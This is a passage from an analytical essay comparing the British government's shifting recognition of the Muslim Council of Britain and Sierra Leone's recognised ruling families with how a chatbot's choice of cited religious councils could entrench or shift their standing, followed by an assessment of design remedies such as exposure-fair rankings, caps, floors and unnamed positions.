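After suicide bombers attacked London in July 2005, Blair still invited MCB leaders to a meeting on preventing extremism. Press coverage became less friendly that August, when The Observer and the BBC's *Panorama* examined the views of some MCB affiliates and critics attacked Sacranie for attending a memorial for the founder of Hamas. The MCB was also boycotting Holocaust Memorial Day, arguing that the event should commemorate all genocides equally. Within a year, ministers had left the MCB out of consultations by their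 new Commission on Integration and Cohesion.

In July 2006 several mainstream politicians attended the launch of the Sufi Muslim Council, which had official support. (Sufism is Islam's mystical tradition.) That October the communities secretary, Ruth Kelly, announced that "our strategy of funding and engagement must shift significantly" towards organisations that took a lead against extremism. Muhammad Abdul Bari, the new leader of the Muslim Council of Britain (MCB), called the speech patronising and objected to a policy of funding only those who supported the government. He and his colleagues had reportedly missed the speech because they were meeting the Home Secretary, whose department still recognised the MCB while Kelly's was withdrawing recognition.

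Kelly could have defended the change as a correction. Barelwis, whose form of Islam draws heavily on Sufism, are the largest Sunni group in Britain, yet the MCB had attracted few of their activists. In 2003 McLoughlin estimated that a third to a half of the MCB's central committee had links to organisations with an Islamist heritage, mostly connected with Jamaat-e-Islami, a South Asian movement that seeks to organise politics and society on Islamic principles. The British Muslim Forum, which had ties to the Sufi Muslim Council, represented about 300 mosques, mainly Barelwi ones. Anyone who weighted Muslim organisations by their following would have wanted to include it.

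But Kelly judged organisations by what they did about extremism rather than by how many Muslims followed them. The Sufi Muslim Council met this standard easily, because it agreed with ministers that established Muslim organisations had done too little to prevent radicalisation. It was much less clear how many Muslims followed it. Sufis in Britain belong to many separate orders, each loyal to its own teachers, and McLoughlin doubted in 2008 whether a new national body could unite them.

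Neither organisation replaced the MCB. In 2007 the British Muslim Forum joined a national advisory board for mosques, but the MCB had a seat on it too. Braginskaia reports that the government's cooperation with both the Forum and the Sufi Muslim Council ended during Labour's later years in office, and that neither had gained as much credibility as the MCB.

McLoughlin does not say how much public money followed Kelly's speech, though he notes that the government largely funded the Radical Middle Way, a project that toured Islamic scholars around British cities to argue against extremism. Most of these scholars came from abroad, and the MCB thought bringing them in was "colonialist".

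### The break of 2009 and the later ban

In 2009 the MCB's deputy leader, Daud Abdullah, signed the Istanbul Declaration, a response to Israel's recent war in Gaza. It urged Muslims to treat the sending of foreign warships to stop arms reaching Gaza as a declaration of war. The government took this as a call to attack the Royal Navy. Abdullah answered that the text didn't mention British troops and that he didn't condone attacks on them. The MCB said he had signed in a personal capacity. The communities secretary, Hazel Blears, demanded his resignation, and relations between the government and the MCB broke down.

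Middle East Eye's *How the Muslim Council of Britain was left out in the cold* reports that Abdullah resigned and that contact then resumed. Leaders of the Muslim Council of Britain (MCB) mention the demand but no resignation, and link the renewed contact to the arrival of a new communities secretary. The MCB dates that contact to January 2010, so the break lasted a year at most. Later governments have nevertheless traced their policy of "non-engagement" to 2009.

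The Conservative-led coalition that took office in 2010 preferred local projects and treated Muslims as individual citizens rather than as a community with a spokesman. Its Liberal Democrat ministers did meet the MCB. It is less clear whether its Conservative ministers did. Middle East Eye reported in 2024 that they had, but its article *Senior Labour MP meets Muslim Council of Britain despite 'disengagement' policy* reported that they had refused. Civil servants stayed in touch with the MCB until March 2020, when it published a dossier alleging Islamophobia by more than 300 people, including Conservative MPs and government advisers. Soon afterwards the communities secretary, Robert Jenrick, wrote to departments telling them to stop all contact. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that this was retaliation for the dossier.

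The official explanation, from a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament, is that earlier MCB leaders took positions that "contradict our fundamental values" and that nobody has explicitly retracted them. This is at least partly out of date. The MCB ended its boycott of Holocaust Memorial Day, and its leaders wrote in 2020 that it had been right to do so. The government may have other statements in mind, such as the Istanbul Declaration, but the answer doesn't identify any.

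The ban also affected organisations that dealt with the MCB. Until November 2023 the MCB vouched for imams who applied to become military chaplains. When The Daily Telegraph revealed the arrangement, ministers ordered the Ministry of Defence to end it. In January 2024 the communities secretary, Michael Gove, told the Inter Faith Network, a charity founded in 1987, that he was minded to withdraw its funding because one of its trustees belonged to the MCB. The charity kept the trustee, lost the money and announced in February that it would close. The loss of funding gave other charities a reason to avoid MCB members, even if they had no objection to them.

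### Labour returns, with new partners

Labour's leaders met the Muslim Council of Britain (MCB) while in opposition, but kept the ban on engaging with it once in government. Boffey (2024) reported in *Muslim body calls on Labour to stop freezing it out of talks* that the MCB described itself as "heavily engaged" with the party's senior figures before the election. Middle East Eye's *UK government ignored Muslim Council of Britain during far-right riots* reports that ministers did not answer the MCB's messages in the summer of 2024, while rioters were attacking mosques. More than 80 Muslim organisations then urged the government to engage with elected Muslim representatives, and named the MCB specifically.

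In January 2025 Stephen Timms, a minister, attended the MCB's annual dinner and was reminded of his duty to follow government policy, according to The Irish News. Later that year, Middle East Eye reported that the government's working group on a definition of Islamophobia had heard from the National Secular Society and Humanists UK, but that the government had prevented it from consulting the MCB, which had helped to put religion in the census. The government adopted a definition of anti-Muslim hostility in March 2026.

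Saphirnews' *Royaume-Uni : la main tendue d'Andy Burnham aux musulmans* reports that in July 2025 the government chose and funded the British Muslim Trust, started by two charitable foundations, to replace the charity Tell MAMA in monitoring anti-Muslim hatred. Another new organisation, the British Muslim Network, has help from a charity linked to a former Archbishop of Canterbury. Middle East Forum's *U.K. Labour Minister Begs Forgiveness from New Muslim Organization*, an article hostile to the MCB, presents the Network as the MCB's intended replacement. Such backing can help an organisation gain access to government, but it is not evidence that the organisation has a following among Muslims.

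Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and kept the policy. On 27 October he held his first Downing Street meeting with Muslim leaders. LBC's *British Muslims have 'lived through some of worst examples of division'* named guests including the heads of the Muslim Women's Network and the British Muslim Trust, but nobody from the MCB. The next day, The National's *UK leader Burnham promises to fight anti-Muslim hatred after 'decade of division'* (2026) quoted the Trust's chief executive, Akeela Ahmed, at length. This is a small, clear example of the visibility link, in which an invitation leads to press coverage. The same article used Tell MAMA's figures for hate incidents in London, so Tell MAMA was still of some use to journalists after losing its official role.

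The ban doesn't cover every level of government. The MCB's leaders wrote in 2020 that the Scottish and Welsh governments dealt formally with its regional affiliates. The MCB's deputy leader met the mayor of Greater Manchester in November 2026, according to the Muslim Council of Britain's *MCB meets Greater Manchester Mayor, Bev Craig* (2026).

There is some dispute about whether the policy exists in writing. Begum (2026) announced in *A historic relic*, an MCB statement, that freedom of information requests had turned up no written policy at any department approached. GB News had reported in *Minister urged to 'come clean' after attending Muslim Council event* that the communities ministry held "some information" about internal discussions of the MCB but refused to release it. Both reports can be true, since notes of a discussion need not set out a policy. Ministers have still repeatedly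 stated the policy in written answers to Parliament, most plainly in March 2026, when one replied that it "has not changed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Muslim Council of Britain* (2026).

### Whom the MCB represents

Critics of the MCB mainly complain that people with Islamist sympathies have had too much influence in it, that it leaves out large parts of the community, and that its leaders answer to too few people. McLoughlin's committee figures partly support the first complaint, though he adds that the label "reformist Islamism" covers a range of changing views and that the activists concerned often had the energy and skills the work required. On the second, one of Braginskaia's interviewees said that younger Muslims see community leaders as out-of-touch "uncles". The third was fair for many years, because a few dozen members of the MCB's national council chose its leader in private.

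The dispute has since become harsher. In September 2026 the MCB responded to claims by the Free Speech Union (a campaign group) and others that it was an extremist organisation. Its statement, *MCB Response To Bad Faith Actor Claims* (Begum, 2026), dismissed the claims as made in bad faith.

The MCB's leaders reply that they have never claimed to be the only voice of British Muslims. They deny that Jamaat-e-Islami ever dominated the organisation, and argue that affiliates would have left or voted the leadership out if it had served one faction. Every two years, delegates from the affiliates elect a national council, and since a constitutional change they have also elected the leader directly. The twelve-member executive in 2020 included four women, three people from Shia backgrounds and two of African heritage. In 2021 the MCB elected Zara Mohammed, then 29, as its first female leader.

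These reforms address the complaint about private elections well, but only partly address the one about missing groups. Delegates represent institutions, so a woman who attends no mosque has no vote, and neither does a member of a mosque that hasn't joined. A diverse executive can still come from a narrow range of organisations. But none of the bodies that governments preferred has published a stronger claim to an elected mandate. Burnham's guests included the heads of a think tank and a charity, whom nobody had elected to represent Muslims.

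### Did recognition make the MCB dominant?

If the MCB had depended on ministers for its position, one would expect affiliates to leave once ministers withdrew. The available figures show no such fall. The last column divides the Muslim population by the number of affiliates:

| Year | Relations with central government | Affiliates | Muslims in Britain | Muslims per affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
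| 2004 | Regular meetings | 395 | 1.6 million | 4,100 |
| 2014 | Informal contact only | about 500 | 2.7 million (2011) | 5,400 |
| 2020 | Officials end contact | about 500 | 3.5 million | 7,000 |

Middle East Eye still reported more than 500 affiliates in 2026, so the MCB kept up its numbers through two decades of mostly poor relations with the government. It had about a quarter more affiliates in 2014 than in 2004 and has stayed near 500 since, while the Muslim population more than doubled between 2004 and 2020. This comparison is rough, because some of the growth between 2004 and 2014 may have come before Kelly's speech, the number of mosques doesn't grow as fast as the population, and small affiliates can stay for only £100 a year.

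The figures have two possible explanations. The MCB may never have owed its position to Blair, because it had built support among hundreds of organisations before he met it. Or the early years of favour may have given it a lead that it kept after the favour ended, which would be entrenchment. Zara Mohammed's comment in 2024 that "there is no replacement" fits both explanations. They are hard to tell apart because nobody can rerun the period without Labour's support, in the way the Music Lab experimenters reran their market, and because ministers had good reason to choose a body that was already the broadest available.

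The MCB was also much less dominant among Muslims than among Muslim organisations. In 2006, after it had been the government's main Muslim partner for nearly a decade, the polling company Populus asked 1,003 Muslims which organisation represented their views. The MCB came first, ahead of the British Muslim Forum, but only 7% chose it, and 52% said that none of the organisations listed represented them. This is fairly strong evidence that access to ministers doesn't easily win an organisation the allegiance of a community's members. It isn't conclusive, because no earlier poll shows where the MCB started, and by 2006 it had already begun to lose favour.

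### Did official favour cost it credibility?

Many observers have believed that Muslims who distrusted the state would turn away from its chosen partners. A 2007 LSE blog post predicted that the government's disapproval would make the MCB very popular with disgruntled young Muslims. The MCB's leaders wrote in 2020 that its years out of favour may have increased its support by making its independence more visible. They cite two 2015 polls. In one, 55% of Muslims agreed that the MCB did a good job of representing Muslims' views, and in the other, 51% agreed that it represented their own.

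The 7% in 2006 and the 51% in 2015 are not directly comparable because they come from different questions. In 2006 people chose from a list of organisations. In 2015 they heard one name and said whether they agreed with a favourable statement about it, and people tend to agree with such statements. A respondent could honestly answer "none" to the first question and "agree" to the second. Between the two surveys, the MCB had also opened its elections and dropped its boycott of Holocaust Memorial Day, so even a real increase could have had causes other than official disapproval.

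The Sufi Muslim Council had the government's approval from its first day and never gained much credibility, but it had few followers to begin with and would probably have failed under a neutral government too. Braginskaia attributes its weakness, and that of the British Muslim Forum, to a narrow base of support. Its history does show that government favour could not create a following where little existed.

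Closeness to ministers did create some resentment. One of Braginskaia's interviewees thought the MCB had become too close to Labour before falling out with it. In 2005 members of radical groups, who considered the MCB too moderate, stormed its election meeting. But they were a fringe and were unlikely to have followed the MCB even if ministers had ignored it. A proper test of the claim would have asked the same Muslims, before and after 2006, about the MCB and their trust in the state.

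Braginskaia's comparison of the MCB with the Russia Council of Muftis, founded in 1996, shows why such bodies accept the risk. Both face the same pressures from officials and believers. The MCB could criticise the government's counter-terrorism policy openly because it could still work with trade unions, churches, local authorities and sympathetic members of Parliament. In Russia, the state deals with a few central Muslim organisations that compete for its favour and have few other routes to influence.

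The Russian council tested those limits around 2010, when it publicly criticised officials over the shortage of mosques for Muslim migrants. State advisers began to promote rival Muslim bodies, which the council took as punishment. It appealed to Vladimir Putin, who promised that nobody would intervene in Muslim affairs by backing new organisations. The council then became more conciliatory again. Its leaders admitted that closeness to the state didn't always win them support among Russian Muslims, but they thought losing access would be worse.

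## Sierra Leone's recognised ruling families

The families that British colonial officials recognised in Sierra Leone kept their position permanently, first by custom and later by law, whereas British ministers could stop meeting a Muslim organisation whenever they chose. Most of the country consists of chiefdoms, each under a paramount chief who raises taxes, settles disputes and controls land. Only members of a recognised ruling family may stand for the office. Some chiefdoms have one such family and others have many, so researchers can study whether a community does better when an outsider recognises several rivals instead of one.

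### How the families gained their place

In 1896 Governor Cardew declared a protectorate over the interior, and rulers who had signed treaties with Britain as independent chiefs became subordinates of the government in Freetown. Officials then set up a system in which a "Tribal Authority" of five to 15 headmen and subchiefs elected a paramount chief for life. Recognition increased a chief's power as well as his prestige. Before the protectorate, a subject in dispute with his ruler could appeal to a neighbouring ruler, but afterwards the paramount chief was the highest authority in civil cases.

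The government keeps no official list of ruling families, but people in each chiefdom largely agree on who they are. When someone disputes a candidate's claim, the outcome often depends on whether British officials accepted one of his relatives as eligible before independence in 1961.

In *Chiefs* (2014), Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson reconstructed the missing list. In 2011, local researchers visited all 149 chiefdoms and interviewed the elders who preserve each chiefdom's oral history, known in Sierra Leone as "encyclopedias". They also visited every ruling family, so that no one family could dictate the account, and compared the results with colonial archives where these had survived the civil war. The average chiefdom had four ruling families. According to the chiefdom data in their *Online Appendix for “Chiefs”* (2013), nine chiefdoms had only one, while Bureh Kasseh Makonteh had 12.

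### Why the number looks accidental

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the number of ruling families in a chiefdom depended mostly on luck, such as whether an early chief left a son. This matters because a comparison of chiefdoms with few and many families would show little if prosperous places had attracted more families. In Koya, Chief Kormeh left no son when he died in 1920, so a man from another family became regent, and that family gained the right to compete for the chieftaincy. In Bagbo, the founder also died without sons. His aide served as regent, his daughter's son later became chief, and both men's families became ruling families. Nearby Simbaru always had a male heir and still has one ruling family. In the six chiefdoms whose histories they describe, the number was settled by about 1920.

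The researchers also checked whether chiefdoms with many families had started out richer. Colonial tax assessments from 1898–1902, which they could match to 87 chiefdoms, showed no such pattern. The number of families also didn't vary noticeably with distance from the coast, rivers or old trade routes. But chiefdoms in the top quarter by number of families were roughly 10 kilometres closer to the railway and 16 kilometres closer to the main towns than those in the bottom quarter. That could have helped their schools, so the researchers repeated their estimates with controls for geography.

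### Schooling, health and land

When more families compete, a candidate needs a wider alliance to win, and a family that governs badly is easier to replace. In 2009, the researchers saw the electors in Sogbini replace a family that had ruled since the first treaty with the British, because its last chief had reportedly spent more time drinking than governing.

The table compares the quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest families (1.8 on average) with the quarter with the most (7.7). The first two columns of figures are simple percentages. The others convert the study's estimates into the percentage-point difference associated with having 7.7 families rather than 1.8. These estimates compare people within the same district and adjust for characteristics such as age and ethnicity.

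| Outcome | Fewest families | Most families | Estimated difference | With geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literate | 31% | 33% | +7 | +5 |
| Primary schooling | 37% | 36% | +7 | +5 |
| Secondary schooling | 16% | 17% | +5 | +4 |
| Works outside farming | 11% | 16% | +2 | +2 |
| Anaemia in children under five | 52% | 47% | −13 | −19 |
| Had to ask the chief to use a rice plot | 16% | 9% | −8 | −6 |
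| Wants more respect for authority | 46% | 42% | −12 | −13 |
| Went to a community meeting | 42% | 34% | −12 | −14 |
| Helped to clear roads | 43% | 28% | −12 | −13 |

Households in chiefdoms with many ruling families also had better housing and more possessions. The land figures suggest that chiefs' control over land is one reason. A chief who decides who may farm can charge for permission or favour his relatives, and farmers have less reason to invest in land they might lose. People born outside a chiefdom were particularly vulnerable to this control, but they were more likely to have the right to sell their land where there were more ruling families.

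The first few rivals seem to matter most. The estimates use the natural logarithm of the number of families, so each doubling has the same effect. For literacy the coefficient is 0.046, which gives

0.046 × ln(2 ÷ 1) = 0.032

for a move from one family to two, or about three percentage points. Going from six to seven adds less than one. If this carried over to the three councils, recognising a second council would help members more than recognising a seventh, but the reason it helps in Sierra Leone is that the second family can take the first one's office.

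### More respect for less constrained chiefs

In a 2007 survey of about 5,100 heads of household, Acemoglu and colleagues found that where there were fewer ruling families, people were more likely to say that the country needed more respect for authority and that only older people were mature enough to lead. They were also more likely to attend community meetings, belong to savings groups, labour gangs and secret societies, and help clear the roads. If chiefs with few rivals govern worse, their people might have been expected to respect them less and avoid their meetings.

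Acemoglu and colleagues read such activity as elite control, though political scientists often treat it as a sign of healthy local democracy. A chief can use a community meeting to watch people and give them instructions. The anthropologist William Murphy described meetings in Sierra Leone that gave the appearance of consensus to decisions already made in private. Villagers who need the chief's favour to get land have good reason to attend, and after years of cultivating him they also stand to lose if his power declines. When the researchers asked a paramount chief in Kono District whether he could sway his people's votes for the national government, he replied, "if I say left they go left".

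Another possibility is that people organise to defend themselves against a chief whom no rival can restrain. Acemoglu and colleagues reject this because the same people express more respect for authority, which would be odd if they were meeting to resist it. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a study of western India by Anderson, François and Kotwal, who found worse development but more civic activity where one landowning elite dominated.

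Elite control fits these results well, but the study measured attendance at meetings, not what happened there, and paramount chiefs had organised some of the meetings. The question about respect didn't mention chiefs. People with less schooling may be more deferential to authority in general, and the estimates for these attitudes don't adjust for schooling. Some of the respect could therefore come from poor schools rather than from dependence on the chief's favours.

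Whatever its cause, the finding is a problem for plural weighting. Legitimacy here means a belief that an authority is entitled to decide, which is close to respect. A designer who measured standing by asking people how much they respected their authorities could give the most weight to those that had faced the least competition.

### Doubts about cause and effect

The unadjusted percentages show little sign of a large effect on education. Literacy was only two points higher in the top quarter than in the bottom, and primary schooling was slightly lower. Kpeje West, with one ruling family, had a literacy rate of 43%, while Tambakha, with nine, had 19%. These two chiefdoms are in different districts, and comparing within districts is a sensible way to remove regional differences. But the case for better schooling then depends heavily on the statistical adjustments, while the differences in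 meetings and road clearing are plain without them.

The most important adjustment is for mergers. In the late 1940s and 1950s, colonial officials combined some small chiefdoms to make tax collection easier, and each new chiefdom inherited the ruling families of its parts. Mergers formed only 2% of chiefdoms in the quarter with the fewest ruling families, compared with 72% in the quarter with the most. Of the 19 chiefdoms with seven or more families, 17 were merged. Their large number of families is due more to administrators' decisions than to chance differences in which families had heirs. Those decisions may have depended on local conditions that also affected schools.

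The researchers controlled for whether a chiefdom had been merged, but this treats a merger of two chiefdoms the same as a merger of three. The families in a merged chiefdom may also compete less than their number suggests, because the law now requires elections there to follow a rotation. This objection is weaker when comparing chiefdoms with one family to those with three or four, because most of those chiefdoms were never merged.

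The timing of the literacy gap somewhat supports the causal claim. The gap was close to zero among people born before 1918, and the estimate implies about 1.5 points for those born in 1939–43, 4.5 for those born ten years later and nearly seven for those born in 1979–83. An advantage that predated the chiefs should have shown up earlier, though there were so few schools then that there was probably little literacy to compare. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that chiefs gained more say over education spending in the 1950s and early 1960s. The mergers came at about the same time, so the dates can't separate the two explanations.

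The count of families might be biased, for example if interviewers found more families in places that looked prosperous. The researchers worked in changing pairs, and the results stayed much the same after adjusting for who had done the interviews. Acemoglu and colleagues also randomly reassigned the numbers of families among chiefdoms 1,000 times. For each of the six outcomes they tested, the real association was stronger than chance would readily produce. This makes a chance result unlikely, but the test cannot rule out that an unmeasured difference between chiefdoms explains the association.

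### Who stayed off the list

Sierra Leone's *Chieftaincy Act, 2009* limits candidates to families whose ruling houses existed at independence on 27 April 1961. It also forbids ministers, officials and political parties to favour any candidate. The state must therefore be neutral among the eligible families, but no one else may compete. Plural weighting can have the same flaw if a designer weights the three councils impartially but never reconsiders which councils to include.

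In a speech published by The Sierra Leone Web, the government defended the 1961 date, arguing that the British had played an important part in establishing the chieftaincy and that the question of ruling houses was "already well settled" by independence. It also mentioned allegations that politicians had later interfered by recognising new houses. In 1983 President Siaka Stevens installed a loyalist, J. B. Bunduka, as chief of Mandu, where the Coombers were the only ruling family. Rebels killed Bunduka in 1991, and his relatives no longer count as a ruling family. None of the families that politicians added in seven chiefdoms has been able to stand for chief since the civil war.

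The cut-off can therefore protect a community from politicians who want to add their friends, but it does so by treating the colonial government's choices as the last valid ones. Stevens's failure also suggests that an outsider's recognition does not always create lasting legitimacy. Many of the families the British recognised already had a local following. In parts of Nigeria that had no chiefs, colonial officials appointed some, and according to Acemoglu and colleagues, these chiefs could not keep their legitimacy after independence.

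Members of a listed family didn't all have an equal chance of becoming chief. JURIST's *Sierra Leone judge rules woman can become local chief* (2010) reports that the High Court ruled that year that Iye Kendor Bandabla could compete for paramount chief despite an earlier ban. Women could already become chiefs in the south, but traditionalists elsewhere had kept them out.

When only a few families may compete for a chieftaincy, people have reason to dispute who belongs to them. In Sanda Magbolontor, which has four ruling families, a dispute over who could stand for one of them delayed the election of a chief for nearly seven years. Forum News Sierra Leone's *High Court Overturns Controversial 2018 Ruling in Paramount Chieftaincy Dispute* (2024) reports that the court overturned a judgment that had declared one man the only eligible candidate from his ruling family. The local government minister,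 Tamba Lamina, said in October 2023 that the government wanted to review the Chieftaincy Act (Fofanah, *Sierra Leone to review Chieftaincy Act*, 2023). His stated aim was to give chiefdoms a part in local government, which would not by itself admit new families.

All 149 chiefdoms restrict the office of chief to recognised families. Without an open chiefdom for comparison, we can't tell from them how much harm excluding outsiders has done. The study supports having several eligible families rather than one, but it can't show whether either is better than having no family restriction.

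### What a chatbot's list lacks

An AI system has no comparable legal power over a community. If a chatbot cites only the elders and the scholars, members can still follow the Assembly, pay it dues and vote in its elections. In Sierra Leone, a leader from an unrecognised family can't become paramount chief, however many people want him. The two cases would be much more alike if a government or court adopted a chatbot's list as its register of religious authorities.

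Paramount chiefs can also compel people. In 1966 councillors in Yawbeko complained that their chief had taken land unfairly and forced residents to build roads to his farms. The district officer warned the petitioners, who had to sign an apology. Yawbeko had four ruling families, so having recognised rivals did not guarantee protection. A council that gains from AI citations usually cannot tax or jail its members, who may be able to leave without losing their land. Any harm from entrenchment should therefore be smaller than in a chiefdom.

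Change was slow, partly because chiefs serve for life and partly because schooling takes a generation to show its effects. A developer can change a chatbot's sources in an afternoon. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also lets a company make several councils more or less visible before their members notice.

The researchers attribute the benefit of having several ruling families to the chance that a bad chief's family would lose the next election. A chatbot doesn't create that chance by naming three councils. Naming them helps only if community members can compare the councils' conduct and act on what they learn.

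## Ways to limit the effect and what each costs

Every choice a chatbot's designer makes affects the councils. Naming the Assembly makes it better known, while omitting it leaves the elders and the scholars to share the attention. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no response to a political topic is neutral, because doing nothing favours the stronger side and a moderate view is still a view. They add that nobody can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because educational institutions inevitably skew the social climate.

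Both works also cite Joseph Raz's reply that neutrality can be a matter of degree. In the three-council model, equal citations shrink the elders' following, squared citations enlarge it, and proportional citations leave it unchanged. A designer can compare these effects by size and direction. Consequences are also at least partly knowable, since researchers have measured how much moving a search result changes its clicks.

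Choosing a baseline for measuring the effect is harder. Proportional weighting looks neutral if the baseline is the present balance among authorities, but not if it is the balance that might have emerged without the chatbot. A designer has to choose between these baselines before she can say whether a remedy works.

### Weights that follow the members

The designer could measure the councils' standings before launch and never update the weights. Growth caused by the chatbot then can't increase a council's weight, and councils gain nothing by exaggerating their numbers later. But whichever council was largest on the day of the survey keeps its advantage. In the earlier model, frozen weights kept the elders first even though members who chose for themselves ranked them last. It is also hard to measure standings free of chatbot influence once people are already asking chatbots about the community.

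Updating the weights in proportion to standing removes that permanent advantage but still slows change. A third option is to weight the councils by the choices of members who have recently chosen without the chatbot. When those members split 20/30/50, this rule closes 30% of the remaining gap each round, compared with 10% under proportional weights. This helps rising councils, because change happens as fast as if the chatbot's users had also chosen unaided. But the members who choose without the chatbot may be few and unusual, and the chatbot would give the Assembly the most room while most of the community still followed someone else.

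Even with the right weights, a list ordered by size may not direct attention in those proportions. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six job applicants. Between 78% and 80% of employers would find each of the three men relevant, and between 75% and 77% each of the three women. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. On a standard assumption about how attention falls with position, the women then get about 45% less exposure. (The paper says 30%, which seems to be the gap on a scale where first place counts as 1.)

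Their solution is to draw the order by lottery. If P(i, j) is the chance that item i appears in position j, and v(j) is the attention that position gets, then

Exposure(i) = sum over j of P(i, j) × v(j)

An algorithm finds the chances that serve users best while meeting a chosen fairness rule, then converts them into a set of ordinary rankings, each with its own probability.

Singh and Joachims tested several rules for distributing exposure in a ranking. Giving men and women equal average exposure lowered the ranking's usefulness to employers by only 0.4%. If the women's relevance were 1–3%, the same rule would lower usefulness by more than a fifth, because it ignores relevance. A second rule makes exposure proportional to relevance. It changed the ranking of a sample of news articles from two sources only a little, because the original order was already nearly fair by that standard. The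 tests were calculations that assumed the true relevance was known, and no readers took part.

The method would help when the councils are close in size. At 36/34/30, a fixed order gives the elders about 52% of the attention if readers behave like the searchers described earlier. The designer could instead use three orders:

| Order of names | Share of users who see it |
|---|---|
| Elders, scholars, Assembly | 44% |
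| Scholars, Assembly, elders | 32% |
| Assembly, elders, scholars | 24% |

Each authority's share of attention would then match its share of members. No lottery could do this for a council followed by 90% of members, because even always being listed first would bring it less than 90% of the attention. Singh and Joachims show that, for this reason, no ranking can meet some fairness targets. They also suggest giving each user the same order every time, which avoids confusion but means that one user always sees the scholars first while her neighbour always sees the elders first.

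### Equal shares, caps and floors

A designer who wants to help the smaller councils doesn't have to make all the citations equal. Suppose the chatbot has been citing by squared standing, and she spreads 30% of the citations equally instead. The elders' share of citations falls from 65.8% to

0.7 × 65.8 + 0.3 × 33.3 = 56.1%

and their standing after one round is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 56.1, or 51.2%. The table compares this with two other remedies. The cap limits the elders to half the citations and divides the excess between the others by the same squared rule. All figures are percentages for elders/scholars/Assembly.

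| Rule | After one round | After ten rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared standing only | 53.2/28.7/18.1 | 86.8/9.2/4.0 | 100/0/0 |
| 30% spread equally | 51.2/29.3/19.5 | 63.4/21.3/15.3 | 77/11.5/11.5 |
| 50% spread equally | 49.9/29.7/20.4 | 49.6/27.7/22.7 | 50/25/25 |
| Elders capped at 50% | 50.0/30.9/19.1 | 50.0/43.0/7.0 | 50/50/0 |

Spreading 30% equally slows the elders' rise, but they still reach about 77% of the community. Spreading half equally keeps them near 50%, but the scholars lose members to the Assembly, a shift that an auditor tracking only the largest council would miss. The cap also holds the elders steady, but the scholars gain instead and the Assembly still disappears.

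A floor would protect the Assembly by guaranteeing every council a minimum share of citations. But a floor of 10% would give the fourth council, which has 2% of members, five times its proportional weight. If that council split into five, the floors would guarantee the five new councils a combined half of all citations.

### Room for newcomers

A newcomer may need only a first chance to be noticed, rather than a permanent minimum level of exposure. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (2005), Pandey, Roy and colleagues proposed giving unvisited web pages that chance. The search engine keeps one list of known pages in order of popularity and another of unvisited pages in random order. It fills each place in the results by random choice, usually taking the next popular page but sometimes an unvisited one. After simulating many kinds of online community, the researchers recommended a 10% chance of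 an unvisited page, possibly exempting the top result.

They also ran a live test on a website of jokes and quotations. Over 45 days, 962 volunteers voted on whether items were funny. One randomly chosen group saw items ranked by popularity. The other group did too, except that items nobody had viewed appeared in random order from 21st place down. In the last 15 days, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group.

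The result is encouraging, but each group had only one shared popularity list, so the test compared two histories, while Music Lab had eight. It also used a milder scheme than the one Pandey and colleagues recommend. Their theory assigns each page a single quality, defined as how much the average user would like it. Religious councils have no such agreed quality, and an unknown council might be a neglected reform movement or a website run by one man.

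A chatbot could reserve one citation in ten for bodies that few users have encountered. New bodies would gain attention, established ones would lose some, and users would sometimes read about a body they have no use for. In simulations of a similar method for web pages, it made little difference where pages already had very many visitors, so it would probably do little in a close community whose members know every council.

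Someone still has to decide which bodies may enter the draw. The developer could publish conditions, such as signatures from 1,000 members, admit every body that meets them, and remove each one after three years unless it qualifies again. This would avoid a permanently closed list like Sierra Leone's. But a council with paid staff will renew more easily than one run by volunteers, and members may be afraid to sign for a dissenting body. The developer would also become a registrar of religious organisations, and a place on its register might carry more prestige than a citation.

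A developer could go further and give extra weight to groups that earlier authorities had excluded. If a colonial government or a male clergy kept a group out for decades, its small following is partly a result of that exclusion, and proportional weighting preserves the effect. This is a serious argument, and it follows from the point that inaction favours the stronger side. However, the developer would have to judge which groups are small because they were excluded and which because few people agree with them. Open favour from an outsider can also damage the group it is meant to help, and Britain's Sufi Muslim Council gained little credibility from official support. A temporary boost for bodies that members haven't heard of is easier to defend, because a survey can establish whether people have heard of a body but not how large a following it deserves.

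### Positions without names

A chatbot could describe the ban on cremation, the exception where burial is impossible, and the view that families should decide, giving the reasons for each without naming any council. No council would then gain visibility from the answer.

People on opposing sides may well accept such answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. One type of answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% and was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side.

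The study didn't measure how an answer affects an organisation's standing, and approval doesn't show this. Each issue also had only two sides, which the researchers defined with a survey question. The definition can cover three or more sides, but someone must first decide whether the Assembly's view is a separate side or a variant of the scholars'. Fisher and colleagues raise the same difficulty about which views count as "reasonable" and warn that equal treatment can make a weak view look credible.

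If a chatbot leaves out the name of the council behind a ruling, the council gets no credit for its scholars' work, and a user can't check whether the chatbot has reported the ruling correctly. She may also need the name to know whether her family will accept the ruling. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that presenting answers as summaries of existing perspectives adds to an illusion of neutrality and consensus. If users forget that particular councils hold these positions, the councils could lose authority to the chatbot itself.

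### Asking the members

A developer could bypass the councils and ask members what they believe, as Altman suggested doing for the whole world. A survey can reach people who belong to no mosque, temple or council, and a randomly chosen panel can hear the arguments before it answers. Members who disagree with their leaders gain most, though the councils may still influence how members reply.

The developer still writes the questions. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped shape AI-generated images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort. Training then turned people's judgments into choices between pairs of images, although they often had no preference. Members of the invented community could likewise end up choosing among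 three rules on cremation when their real objection was to asking a machine.

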